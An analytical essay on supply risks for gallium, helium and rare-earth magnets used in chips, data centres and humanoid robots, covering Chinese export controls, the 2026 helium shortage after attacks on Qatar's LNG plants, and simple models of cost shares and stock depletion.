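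Some of these figures already look too low. The US Geological Survey put output at 633 tonnes in 2023 (Dair's *Gallium* (2025)) and about 900 tonnes in 2025 (Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026)). The newer figure reduces the 30,000 years to 16,000, which makes no practical difference, but it is also three times the supposedly sustainable rate. Schnebele puts China's production capacity at 1,600 tonnes a year, more than the maximum that Sverdrup and Haraldsson thought possible for the whole world. Plants may not reach their stated capacity, but it is hard to accept a world maximum lower than the capacity companies have already built.

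S&P Global estimates that existing alumina and zinc refineries outside China could produce over three times the world's current gallium output if they installed recovery equipment. Akimitsu, citing a 2016 assessment by Frenzel and colleagues, puts the potential of existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production. China's output has roughly doubled since 2016, so the multiple may now be two or three. The Payne Institute's total of 97 tonnes is far lower because it covers only three alumina refineries, all in G7 countries, and leaves out Australia's large industry.

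A rough check supports the higher estimates. The bauxite mined in 2019 contained about 19,000 tonnes of gallium. Extracting 21% of that would yield about 4,000 tonnes, more than four times the output of 2025. The 21% rests on the assumption that extraction is worthwhile everywhere, but the liquid in a typical refinery contains too little gallium to extract profitably. Recovering some of this gallium would require higher prices or better resins.

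Fast growth is a better reason for concern than the model's ceiling. S&P Global expects demand to grow about 12% a year until 2030. If use kept growing at that rate from 900 tonnes a year, the 610,000 extractable tonnes would last about 37 years, until the early 2060s. Five times as much extractable gallium would last only 13 years longer. But nobody forecasts 12% growth for that long. Annual demand would also exceed all the gallium passing through today's refineries each year a few years before the stock ran out.

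For the next decade or two, gallium supply depends on how many refineries install recovery equipment. Song, Wang and colleagues (2022) reached a less pessimistic result with another system-dynamics model, which links gallium supply to aluminium production up to 2050. They worried that China's aluminium boom would end, but concluded that better recovery, more recycling and lower use per product could reduce the risk if countries acted together.

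### Why a higher price adds little metal

The price of gallium outside China rose about sevenfold between 2023 and 2026. Yet primary production outside China, which excludes recycling, fell from about 12 tonnes in 2023 to 9 in 2025. China's output rose from 621 to 900 tonnes over the same two years.

A higher gallium price increases supply mainly because existing refineries install recovery units. A refinery that makes a million tonnes of alumina a year could recover 26 tonnes of gallium, worth about $8 million at China's domestic price of $300 a kilogram or $55 million at the 2026 price abroad of around $2,100. The higher revenue would interest most managers, but the price abroad could fall before the equipment had paid for itself.

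The Chinese government required the country's expanding aluminium companies to install equipment to recover gallium, and Chinese output rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015. Prices fell, and producers in Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016. China could do the same again, since its idle capacity of about 700 tonnes a year is nearly twice the capacity that companies plan to build elsewhere by 2030.

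S&P Global calculates that new gallium plants need a price of $620 to $700 a kilogram to repay their investors. Once built, they could keep running at $420 to $460, which is still above the Chinese price. A producer therefore needs a government or a customer to guarantee a minimum price, even if the market price is high when construction begins.

The resin is another obstacle because one Chinese company, Sunresin, makes up to 90% of the world's supply. Its product captures more gallium and lasts longer than older materials. CSIS reports that China put the extraction technology under export control in January 2025, and that industry sources said shipments of the best resin had stopped. Refineries outside China can use other methods or expand the small resin plants in the United States and Europe, but both options cost more.

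### The export controls of 2023 to 2027

China began to use this position after the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to it. In July 2023 it announced that, from August, exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences and would have to tell the government who would use the metal. Wachtmeister (2025) concludes in *China's mineral export restrictions* that this first round of controls was mainly a response to the American technology restrictions.

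Gallium exports fell for the rest of 2023, then recovered in 2024 as the government granted licences. But the price in Rotterdam, where traders quote gallium for buyers outside China, rose 43% within a month of the licensing announcement. By early 2024 it was nearly double the price inside China.

On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 Chinese semiconductor companies to its trade blacklist. The next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban also applied to companies in other countries that resold Chinese metal to American buyers. In May 2025 more than ten Chinese ministries began a joint campaign against smuggling, and gallium reached $687 a kilogram in Rotterdam, over 150% above its level before the controls. Meanwhile, prices in China fell, partly because solar manufacturers there were moving away from gallium.

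Schnebele estimates that US imports of gallium metal rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 in 2025, although the ban was in force for most of the year, and that importers paid about 30% more per kilogram. Some of this metal probably came from China through other countries, because so little primary gallium is produced elsewhere. The rest may have been recycled. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers, the thin discs from which companies make chips, fell from 152 to 110 tonnes. Gallium makes up a little under half of a wafer's weight, so the total gallium imported in metal and wafers fell slightly, from roughly 84 to 78 tonnes.

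China suspended the ban for one year in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In November 2026 it extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027, the American broadcaster VOA (2026) reported. The wider US-China trade truce expires on 10 January, so the ban could return soon afterwards.

Even during the suspension, exporters need licences and may not sell to American military users. The price abroad also stayed high. S&P Global attributes the 2026 price of $2,100 to the December 2024 ban, but China had suspended that ban by then. Slow licensing, stockpiling and growing demand probably explain much of the increase, and ending the ban permanently might not lower the price.

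Germanium has been subject to the same controls, but the world depends less on China for it. CSIS puts China's share of germanium production at 68%. The US Department of Defense held a stockpile of germanium in 2023 but none of gallium, according to the United Nations University.

### A cheap input that can stop production

Gallium costs so little per device that even a sevenfold price increase barely matters to the buyer. Home (2025), in *A gallium lens on China's minerals dominance and how to break it*, valued a year's world output at $550 million and saw no effect on the cost of a phone or an electric car. Akimitsu turns this observation into a general argument. Let $C$ be the cost of making a product, $p$ the price of one input and $x$ the quantity of that input in each product. The input's share of the cost is $\theta = px/C$, and

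$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta$$

A 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by $\theta$ per cent. Suppose gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a power supply. If its price rises to seven times the original and the manufacturer keeps using the same amount, the power supply costs 0.6% more (six times 0.1%). As the share approaches zero, price stops mattering and only a shortage in the quantity $x$ can hold up production, as it did when carmakers ran short of rare-earth magnets. Akimitsu therefore concludes that the danger from minerals in computing hardware is that they could become unavailable.

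The US Geological Survey's model of a complete halt to China's net exports of gallium and germanium shows the same imbalance. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024) estimates that losing gallium would reduce American GDP by $3.1 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Losing germanium would reduce it by $0.4 billion, and losing both by $3.4 billion. Metal Tech News (2024) reports that about 40% of the combined loss would fall on makers of semiconductor devices.

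American companies imported about $144 million worth of gallium metal and gallium arsenide wafers in 2024. The estimated loss from a gallium ban is more than 20 times that, but still only about 0.01% of American GDP. CSIS puts the loss at $8 billion, which is above the central estimate and close to the top of the range.

The model appears to have underestimated the effect on prices. It predicted that a total ban would raise the price of gallium by more than 150%, according to Mining Journal's *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole*. The price actually rose by about 600%, even though the ban covered only one country and was no longer in force by 2026. Yet at $2,100 a kilogram, the 19 tonnes that American manufacturers report using each year would cost $40 million. CSIS thinks American use could be up to 200 tonnes once imported components are counted, which would raise the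 cost to $420 million, still far less than AI companies spend on a single large data centre.

Price and availability would be harder to separate in a real shortage than in Akimitsu's argument. If China cut its exports by half, makers of AI equipment could outbid most other users for the rest, as data-centre builders could with copper. But China can also refuse particular customers, because its licensing system requires exporters to name the final user. So far it has singled out American military users, but it could add AI companies.

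Buyers also hold little gallium in reserve. American manufacturers had 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, about two months of reported use. CSIS proposes a government stockpile of 50 tonnes, which would cost about $105 million at the 2026 price. But CSIS says gallium keeps for only a year, so the government would have to sell and replace the metal regularly.

### New plants, scrap and substitutes

High prices and government money have now started a wave of projects. Alcoa approved a 100-tonne plant at its Wagerup refinery in Australia, with up to $200 million in cheap government-backed finance, and aims to start production at the end of 2026. The Greek company Metlen plans 50 tonnes by 2028. In Quebec, Rio Tinto hopes to go from a pilot plant in 2027 to 40 tonnes by 2029. S&P Global counts eight such projects and compares their capacity with demand outside China and Russia:

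| Year | Capacity (tonnes) | Demand (tonnes) | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 20 | 698 | 3% |
| 2028 | 280 | 895 | 31% |
| 2030 | 386 | 1,115 | 35% |

Adding equipment to a working refinery takes a few years, far less time than opening a new copper mine. But companies have delayed such projects before. The owner of a German refinery at Stade announced in 2021 that it would resume gallium production, but it had not done so by early 2026. The owner of the Clarksville smelter in Tennessee, one of the eight projects, put its plans on hold in 2023 because of problems with financing and engineering. The US Geological Survey's *World Minerals Outlook* forecasts that world gallium capacity will stay level or grow moderately until 2029.

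Gallium recycling mainly recovers factory waste. Between 2000 and 2019, chip and LED makers generated about 3,460 tonnes of gallium in manufacturing waste and recovered 27% of it, according to *Global and Regional Gallium Recycling Potential and Opportunities*. Recovering the rest would have added about 125 tonnes a year. Products discarded in the same period contained only 955 tonnes, and recyclers recovered less than 1% of that. But factory waste cannot replace new metal for long, because a factory produces waste only while it is running. Japanese refiners get about 40% of their gallium from scrap and 60% from China.

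Substitutes would let data centres keep working, with some loss of performance. Silicon transistors can convert power, though with higher losses. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in lasers at certain wavelengths, and manufacturers already use it in optical communications. China also dominates indium refining, but less completely. It refined 760 tonnes in 2025, while South Korea refined 180 and Japan 65, according to the US Geological Survey's *Indium* (2026). Redesigning and testing components would still take time, and Schnebele lists no effective substitute for gallium chips in many military uses.

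The IEA expects data centres to need about a tenth of recent world gallium supply in 2030, or roughly 90 tonnes a year. The eight projects could produce four times that amount, and refiners outside China can already purify about 250 tonnes a year. If the new plants open on schedule, data-centre suppliers could meet their needs without China from about 2028 by outbidding other users, although the West as a whole could not. A complete cutoff before then would be much harder to manage, because American factories hold only about two months of stock and almost no primary gallium is for sale from other sources.

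## The helium shortage of 2026

The damage from a helium shortage can be observed, while the damage from a complete gallium cutoff has to be estimated because none has happened yet. In March 2026 war stopped most helium exports from Qatar, which had produced 63 of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025. The United States produced another 81 million. Those two shares alone give helium production an HHI of about 2,900, which is between those of copper mining and gallium production.

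### Where helium comes from and why it is hard to keep

Helium forms underground when uranium and thorium decay. Their atoms emit alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, and each nucleus picks up two electrons to become a helium atom. Over hundreds of millions of years, some of this helium collects under the same layers of rock that trap natural gas. Once it escapes into the air it is too thinly spread to recover cheaply, and it eventually drifts off into space. (The helium-3 that some companies hope to mine on the Moon is a different isotope with other uses.)

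Qatar's natural gas contains only a few hundredths of one per cent helium, too little to justify drilling for helium alone. But Qatar already chills the gas to about −162°C to make liquefied natural gas (LNG) for export. At that temperature methane is liquid and helium is still a gas, so they are easy to separate. Helium output therefore depends on LNG output. Algeria, for example, has the equipment to produce 50 million cubic metres of helium a year but produced only 11 million in 2025 because its LNG plants run at less than 40% of capacity, according to Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium*. The world is not about to run out of helium, since Algeria's reserves of 1.8 billion cubic metres would alone meet world demand for more than nine years.

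Helium is hard to store. The gas takes up about 750 times as much space as the liquid, so suppliers usually ship helium as a liquid at −269°C. Heat slowly gets into the container and boils the helium off, so suppliers have about 45 days to get it to the customer, according to Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*. Helium gas in sealed storage escapes much more slowly. The consultancy TECHCET estimates that 0.1 to 1% leaks out each month, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. But large amounts of gas need underground caverns, which chip factories don't have. The helium consultant Richard Brook thinks chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply. The US government sold its national reserve in 2024.

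### What helium does in a chip factory

Many steps in chipmaking heat the wafer in a vacuum, where no air can carry the heat away. The machine feeds a little helium into the narrow gap between the wafer and its cooled holder. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as air and doesn't react with anything, so it cools the wafer evenly without contaminating it. Uneven cooling can spoil the pattern or leave the wrong amount of an added element in the silicon.

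Technicians also use helium to find leaks, because its atoms pass through gaps too small for most other gases. In other machines, it carries reactive chemicals to the wafer, where they form thin films. At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, 40 to 50% of the machines use helium, and hundreds of production steps require it. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State University, told Marketplace that neon might replace helium for cooling but could cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

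Data centres also use helium more directly, in hard disks. Most disks of 10 terabytes or more are filled with it because it causes less drag on the spinning platters than air does.

Chipmakers account for 10 to 15% of world helium demand according to *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026), or a fifth according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). The rest goes to medical scanners, rockets, welding, laboratories, balloons and other uses.

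### From the strikes to American supply

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, soon closed to most shipping. On 2 March QatarEnergy, the state energy company, stopped producing LNG and its by-products after Iranian attacks on its plants at Ras Laffan and Mesaieed. On 4 March it declared force majeure, invoking the contract clause that excuses a supplier from deliveries it cannot make. MEED's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to customers* takes both dates from the company's statements. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* dates the attacks and the force majeure two days too early.

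Iran struck Ras Laffan again on 18 March. Reuters' *Iran Attack Wipes Out 17% of Qatar's LNG Capacity* (2026) reports that the attacks damaged two of Qatar's 14 LNG production lines and that repairs would take three to five years. The damage cut Qatar's helium capacity by 14%, or about 8.8 million cubic metres a year, which is less than 5% of world supply. Qatar's other 54 million cubic metres were unavailable because the plants had shut down and ships could not safely leave the Gulf. Most of the shortage could therefore end long before the repairs are finished.

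Spot prices doubled within weeks and had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Most buyers have long-term contracts, so their costs rose less. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, raised its helium prices by an average of just over 30% from July.

Other governments then began to restrict helium exports. China did so on 10 July, with immediate effect, as TrendForce's *China Curbs Helium Exports Amid Global Supply Risks* (2026) reports. China has only a small share of the world market, so this mattered far less than the loss of Qatar's supply. Russia also limited exports to keep enough helium for its military, while Ukrainian attacks damaged its energy plants.

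Asian buyers turned to the United States. By mid-July it had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026) in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

### How long a stock lasts

A simple formula shows how much time these buyers had. Let $N$ be a buyer's stock, measured in months of normal use, and $l$ the share of its normal supply that is lost. The buyer can save a share $s$ by using less or recycling more, and can replace a share $r$ from other suppliers. Each month it uses $1-s$ and receives $1-l+r$, so the stock shrinks by the difference, $l-s-r$. The time until it runs out is

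$$T = \frac{N}{l-s-r}$$

If savings and replacements together match the loss, the stock never runs out. The table shows how long it would last if buyers did nothing ($s = r = 0$). The national figures are Qatar's shares of each country's helium imports in 2025. Qatar's share of Taiwan's imports had risen from 46% to 88% in four years (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

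| Buyer | Lost share | With one month's stock | With six weeks' stock | With six months' stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average | 30% | 3.3 months | 4.6 months | 20 months |
| Japan | 37% | 2.7 months | 3.7 months | 16 months |
| South Korea | 65% | 1.5 months | 2.1 months | 9 months |
| Taiwan | 88% | 1.1 months | 1.6 months | 7 months |

Some buyers had less time than the world average. With one month's stock, South Korea would have run out in just under seven weeks, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, in about five.

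In practice, stocks start to run down a little later, because ships that have already left the Gulf keep arriving for several weeks. Individual companies' stocks also differ from the national average, and some held more than six weeks' supply. A Taiwanese analyst estimated that TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, had enough for "several months". On 1 April SemiMedia's *South Korea sees helium supply stable through June despite concerns* (2026) reported that Korean stocks would last until at least June. If Korea had found no additional supply, it would have needed about 2.6 months' stock to last from early March to the end of June.

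### The March warnings and what followed

In March, the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that after two weeks of the Qatar shutdown, gas distributors might have to move their cold-storage equipment and find new suppliers, which could take months. Tom's Hardware based the headline *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* on his warning, but he did not predict that chip factories would stop in two weeks. He expected chipmakers to receive about 95% of the helium they needed, because suppliers give them high priority.

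Chip production held up. In mid-May, ten weeks after the halt, Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output. Hutcheson was checking his own March forecast, and much of his evidence came from chipmakers' statements to investors, whom they had good reason to reassure. But later reports agree with him. At the end of July, Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, reported that Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption to production. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace she had not heard of any chip plant closing.

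Smaller delays did occur. PhoneArena, a consumer technology site, reported that VAT and Mycronic, which supply equipment to the electronics industry, had production delays and longer delivery times. Such delays would slow construction of new chip factories before affecting existing ones, and would be hard to see in 2026 sales figures.

Chip prices are a poor guide to the effect of the helium shortage, because memory chips were already scarce. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that some memory prices rose tenfold in a year and attributes this to demand from AI data centres and a lack of factory capacity. Helium added little to costs by comparison. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point per quarter. Manufacturers with scarce chips to sell could easily afford helium at three times the price.

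### Who went short

If chipmakers used 10 to 20% of the world's helium before the war and kept receiving the same amount, losing Qatar's output would cut everyone else's supply by 37 to 41%, unless stocks or extra production made up for the loss. Scanners and rockets also had priority, so the remaining users could expect deeper cuts.

This fits the few cases on record. CBS News found a university laboratory whose supplier had offered it half as much helium as the year before. Some Japanese distributors restricted sales in the spring, according to TrendForce. Polar Semiconductor, a much smaller buyer than TSMC, reported that one of its three suppliers had limited deliveries. The shortage seems to have hurt mainly research laboratories and other low-priority users, and AI was among the least affected. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics had warned in March that chipmakers might favour AI chips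 over cheaper consumer chips if helium ran short, which would have protected AI further.

### How much recycling and rerouting supplied

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much helium the chipmakers must have saved or replaced. Suppose they began with six weeks' stock and were still running five months after the halt. Taiwan would have had to save or replace at least 60% of its normal supply, and South Korea at least 37%. If ships already at sea kept deliveries going for the first month, the figures fall to 53% and 30%. With six months' stock, neither country would have needed to save or replace any helium by the end of July. Since both had switched to American helium by then, new suppliers probably covered much of the loss.

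American helium exports rose by 70% after the war began, according to CBS News. Before the war, the United States used most of the 81 million cubic metres it produced each year, so it exported less than about 40 million. A 70% rise would add at most 28 million cubic metres a year, or 45% of Qatar's output. The increase could be much smaller if the 70% refers to the value of exports, because prices also rose.

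Rerouting shipments solved the problem for Asian chipmakers but added no helium to the world's supply. Only extra production, withdrawals from storage or lower use could close the worldwide gap. Some suppliers drew on helium stored in salt caverns. Producers also had spare capacity. Before the war, they could make about 207 million cubic metres a year, while demand was about 176 million. If Qatar was running at full capacity before the halt and every other plant did so afterwards, the shortage would have been about 18% of demand.

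Recycling also helped, though its contribution is harder to measure. TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson, but it was already recycling before the war. Its normal purchases were therefore already lower, so only additional recovery counts towards $s$ in the formula. A factory that raises its recovery rate from 80 to 90% halves its helium purchases, because it has to replace only 10% of what it uses instead of 20%. Samsung was speeding up the adoption of its own recycling system, and Chinese firms are developing systems that could recover up to 98%.

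### Supply at the end of 2026

Qatar's exports remained far below normal. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reported in October that QatarEnergy was producing very little LNG and had extended force majeure into early December. Its chief executive expected normal operations within weeks of the strait reopening, apart from the two damaged trains. On 5 December he said those trains would restart by mid-2029 (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*). That is close to the short end of the original estimate.

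Helium was selling for $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet in October, according to 财联社's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026). One analyst had warned in March that prices could again exceed $2,000, as they had in past shortages. Prices in China were lower, at 70 to 95 yuan per cubic metre (roughly $280 to $380 per thousand cubic feet) at the end of November, according to 中金在线's *氦气：氛围向好，价格小幅上行* (2026). China's export restrictions and its purchases of Russian helium may explain part of the difference, though the prices may also be for helium delivered in different forms.

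Kornbluth said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait opened. Deliveries would take longer to recover, but he is probably right about the market, because the damaged trains account for less than 9 million cubic metres a year and the world had about 31 million cubic metres of spare capacity before the war.

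New plants could make the world less dependent on the strait. MEED's *Oman LNG announces helium project* (2026) reports that Oman's LNG company has announced a helium plant at Sur, outside the Gulf. The plant would produce 1,000 tonnes a year (nearly 6 million cubic metres), or 3% of world output. In October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which gives producers access to more federal finance.

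### A longer or wider cut

A longer closure would be harder to manage because stored helium can be drawn down only once. When the caverns run low, other users would have to give up more helium, or new plants would have to open. Chipmakers could still outbid laboratories and balloon sellers for years, since they need much less than the roughly 127 million cubic metres the world produces without Qatar.

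Continued growth would eventually use up that margin. If chipmakers now use a fifth of the world's helium and their use grows by 15% a year, then after about eight and a half years they would need all the helium produced outside Qatar. A factory that now recycles nothing could offset about eleven and a half years of such growth by recovering 80% of its helium, but TSMC has already made most of that saving.

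Losing a second large source would be more serious, but it might not stop chip production either. Wyoming produces about 20% of the world's helium, much of it at a single plant. If all of Wyoming's output were lost while Qatar's supply was still cut off, about 89 million cubic metres a year would remain. That is more than twice what chipmakers use, but getting it to them would take time, and about 200 of the special containers were reportedly stranded near the strait in March.

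An American export ban would be worse for Asia's chipmakers than losing the same amount of helium in an accident. In 2026 the United States was willing to sell to them, and suppliers could give them priority over other customers. A ban would rule out both while Qatar, the other large exporter, was unavailable, leaving no supplier of similar size. If American helium made up 65% of South Korea's supply, as Qatari helium did before the war, a stock equal to six weeks of normal use could cover the loss for about nine weeks.

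## Rare-earth magnets and humanoid robots

Rare-earth magnets ran short in 2025 because the Chinese government restricted exports, whereas a war cut off Qatar's helium. Some carmakers halted production because they lacked the same kind of magnet that robots use in their joints. In 2024 China made 94% of the world's sintered rare-earth magnets, the strongest kind, and Japan made about 5%, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*. The HHI for magnet production is therefore about 8,900, far above helium's and a little below gallium's.

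### Why robot joints use neodymium magnets

An electric motor turns because a magnetic field pushes on wires that carry a current. The turning force, or torque, increases with the strength of the field, the current and the size of the motor. Bigger motors in a robot's arm add weight that the shoulder has to lift, and more current heats the coils and drains the battery. Designers therefore need a stronger field, and magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron (NdFeB) provide the strongest on the market for their size. A humanoid typically has more than 40 servo motors, which move to a precise position and hold it, according to Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*.

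Neodymium and its close chemical relative praseodymium make up over a quarter of the magnet's weight, and most of the rest is iron. When such a magnet gets hot, the field from the motor's coils can permanently weaken it. Replacing a little of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium makes the magnet more resistant to this weakening but somewhat reduces its initial strength. Alden notes in *The robot boom has a magnet problem* that a gram of terbium has the same effect as 2.5 grams of dysprosium but costs over four times as much.

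Robot makers do not disclose how heat-resistant their magnets are. Alden, a researcher at an American think tank, assumes two middle grades, rated for 120°C and 150°C, because the coils in one maker's joint motors can reach 155°C and the magnets stay cooler. Made conventionally, these grades contain 28 and 42 grams of dysprosium per kilogram. A technique called grain-boundary diffusion can halve those amounts by concentrating the dysprosium around the edges of the magnet's crystals, where the magnet starts to weaken. If robot makers use it, a humanoid contains 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium and 0.57 to 1.3 kilograms of neodymium and praseodymium.

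The IEA values the yearly market for magnet rare earths at $6.4 billion, which works out at roughly $70 per kilogram, so a robot contains at most about $100 worth. As with gallium, the danger is losing the supply rather than having to pay more for it.

### From ore to magnet

The difficulty with rare earths is turning the ore into magnets. The elements are not especially rare. Known reserves would last about 400 years at today's rate of use, and China has only half of them.

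Hard-rock mines crush and grind the ore, concentrate the useful minerals and dissolve them with chemicals. Many of the heavier rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, come instead from clays that hold them so loosely that a salt solution can wash them out. Both methods produce a mixture of many rare earths.

Rare earths are hard to separate because they are chemically almost identical. Refiners mix the dissolved elements with an organic liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each pass improved the ratio of two elements by a factor of 1.5, 17 passes would in principle turn an even mixture into one that is 99.9% pure, because $1.5^{17}$ is nearly 1,000. Real plants need dozens to hundreds of stages because they must separate many elements and lose little of any. Separating the heavy rare earths can take up to 40 times as many stages as separating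 the light ones.

The refinery produces separate oxides, which a metal maker turns into metal, usually by passing a current through the oxide in molten salt. Magnet makers then cast the metal with iron and boron into thin flakes, mill the flakes to powder, and press the powder in a magnetic field to line up the grains. They sinter the block (heat it until the grains fuse), cut it to shape, coat it and magnetise it.

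A country that mines rare earths but can't process them has to send its ore to one that can. Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, and it has shipped such ore to China for decades. Outside China and Myanmar, mines produce enough magnet rare earths for 45% of local demand, but refineries cover only 20% and magnet factories 14%. Turning oxide into metal is another bottleneck, because few companies know how to do it. Since December 2023, China has also restricted exports of the technology for nearly every step, and equipment from other suppliers can take several years to arrive.

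Cerium and lanthanum make up almost half the tonnage of rare earths but only a small share of the value, and mine owners have to find buyers for them or absorb their cost. Still, higher prices for magnet metals, unlike higher prices for gallium, encourage new mines.

### How many robots the magnets would allow

Alden reports published estimates of 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets per humanoid robot, while Argus Media's market sources estimate 2 to 4 kilograms. An average electric car contains 1.4 kilograms, according to Alden.

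World magnet output is harder to estimate, but two calculations give a reasonable range. About 90,500 tonnes of the four magnet elements were on the market in 2024, and the IEA equates 57,000 tonnes of magnets with 18,000 tonnes of rare earths. At that ratio, magnet makers would have produced about 287,000 tonnes of magnets if they had used the whole supply and wasted none. The true figure must be lower, because some of the supply goes into ceramics, displays and other products. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that 10 billion humanoids would need 186 times the world's yearly magnet output. If each robot contains 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets, that implies a yearly output of 108,000 to 242,000 tonnes. An output of 240,000 tonnes fits both calculations.

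| Robots per year | Magnets needed (tonnes) | Share of world magnet output | Share of neodymium and praseodymium sales | Share of dysprosium and terbium sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,000–4,500 | 0.8–1.9% | 0.7–1.5% | 0.7–1.7% |
| 10 million | 20,000–45,000 | 8–19% | 7–15% | 7–17% |
| 100 million | 200,000–450,000 | 83–188% | 66–149% | 74–168% |

The last column counts each gram of terbium as 2.5 grams of dysprosium. Its figures are for magnets made with grain-boundary diffusion and would double if robot makers used ordinary magnets.

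Building one million humanoid robots a year would hardly affect the magnet market. Market participants told Argus Media that makers would build 890,000 in 2030, using about 3,200 tonnes of magnets. Industrial robots used 16,800 tonnes in 2025, according to SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook*, so the humanoids would need about a fifth as much.

The Bank of America Institute projects ten million humanoid robots a year for 2035. Their magnets would add a noticeable but manageable amount to demand for rare earths. Demand for magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015, and supply has kept up. At that pace, producers could add enough for ten million robots in about two years if other buyers' use stayed level. The electric cars sold in 2025 already contained as much of the heavy rare earths as 26 million humanoids would.

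Building a hundred million robots a year would require the magnet industry to roughly double or more. At the industry's pace of growth since 2015, doubling would take about eleven years, again assuming no growth elsewhere. Elon Musk's prediction of 10 billion robots by 2040 implies building nearly a billion a year, which would require about 14 times today's magnet output. Ore reserves could support the smaller of these expansions for a long time, but refineries and magnet factories would have to grow much faster than they ever have.

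These shares compare world demand with world supply, but a robot maker outside China can run short at far lower volumes if China refuses to sell.

### Licences, lists and a robot ban

China has restricted rare-earth exports before. In 2010 its quotas raised prices as much as tenfold, and it withdrew them after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. On 4 April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covers magnets containing them, so a magnet with even a little dysprosium needs a licence, although neodymium and praseodymium are not on the list.

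Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, then recovered as officials granted licences. In April, Musk told Tesla's investors that the magnet problem had affected production of Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes. The carmakers' stoppages are stronger evidence of harm because they interrupted large-scale production.

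In October 2025 China announced much wider controls. They added five elements, including holmium, which magnet makers had begun to use in place of dysprosium. They also required licences for foreign-made parts and products that contained more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. China suspended them for a year in November 2025. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The April licences remain in force.

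China continued to restrict particular buyers during the pause. The Bank of Finland institute BOFIT (2026) reports that China added ten American companies to its export control list in June 2026, including the processor USA Rare Earth and MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. Such a listing can hurt even a company that has its own ore. MP's mine at Mountain Pass contains mostly light rare earths, so the company needs another source of dysprosium and terbium. It also needs specialised machines. Gulf News' *How rare earths and 'critical minerals' have become a new geopolitical choke* reports that China listed 14 European entities in July, and that their Chinese suppliers now need special authorisation to sell them rare earths and magnets.

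The dispute reached robots that month, when the United States moved to bar imports of Chinese humanoids. *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry demanded the measure's withdrawal and threatened "resolute" retaliation. It adds that American companies can barely build a competitive robot without Chinese parts. The ban protects these companies from Chinese competitors, but if China stopped selling the magnets, Americans could not buy finished Chinese robots instead. China's own factories would still have both the magnets and the robots. Magnet export controls would therefore slow robot production in the West much more than in the world as a whole.

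### What the $6.5 trillion measures

The IEA estimates that the October controls, if fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. It starts with the magnets that go into 24 types of product, from cars and smartphones to missiles and data-centre servers, and uses them to work out how many of each product depend on magnets. It then multiplies by the price. In outline,

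$$E=\sum_j p_j\,\frac{M_j}{m_j}$$

where $M_j$ is the mass of magnets that makers of product $j$ use in a year, $m_j$ is the mass in each unit and $p_j$ is the unit's price. A $30,000 car therefore counts as $30,000 even if its magnets cost $50. Cars account for over $3 trillion of the total, and data-centre servers for over $350 billion.

The result is the revenue that companies would lose if China refused every licence and they had no way to work around it. If China instead refused a quarter of the licences, and stocks, other suppliers or redesigned motors saved half of the affected sales, the loss would be an eighth of the total, or about $0.8 trillion. A two-month delay, which is closer to what happened in 2025, would cost even less because factories could make up some of the missing output later.

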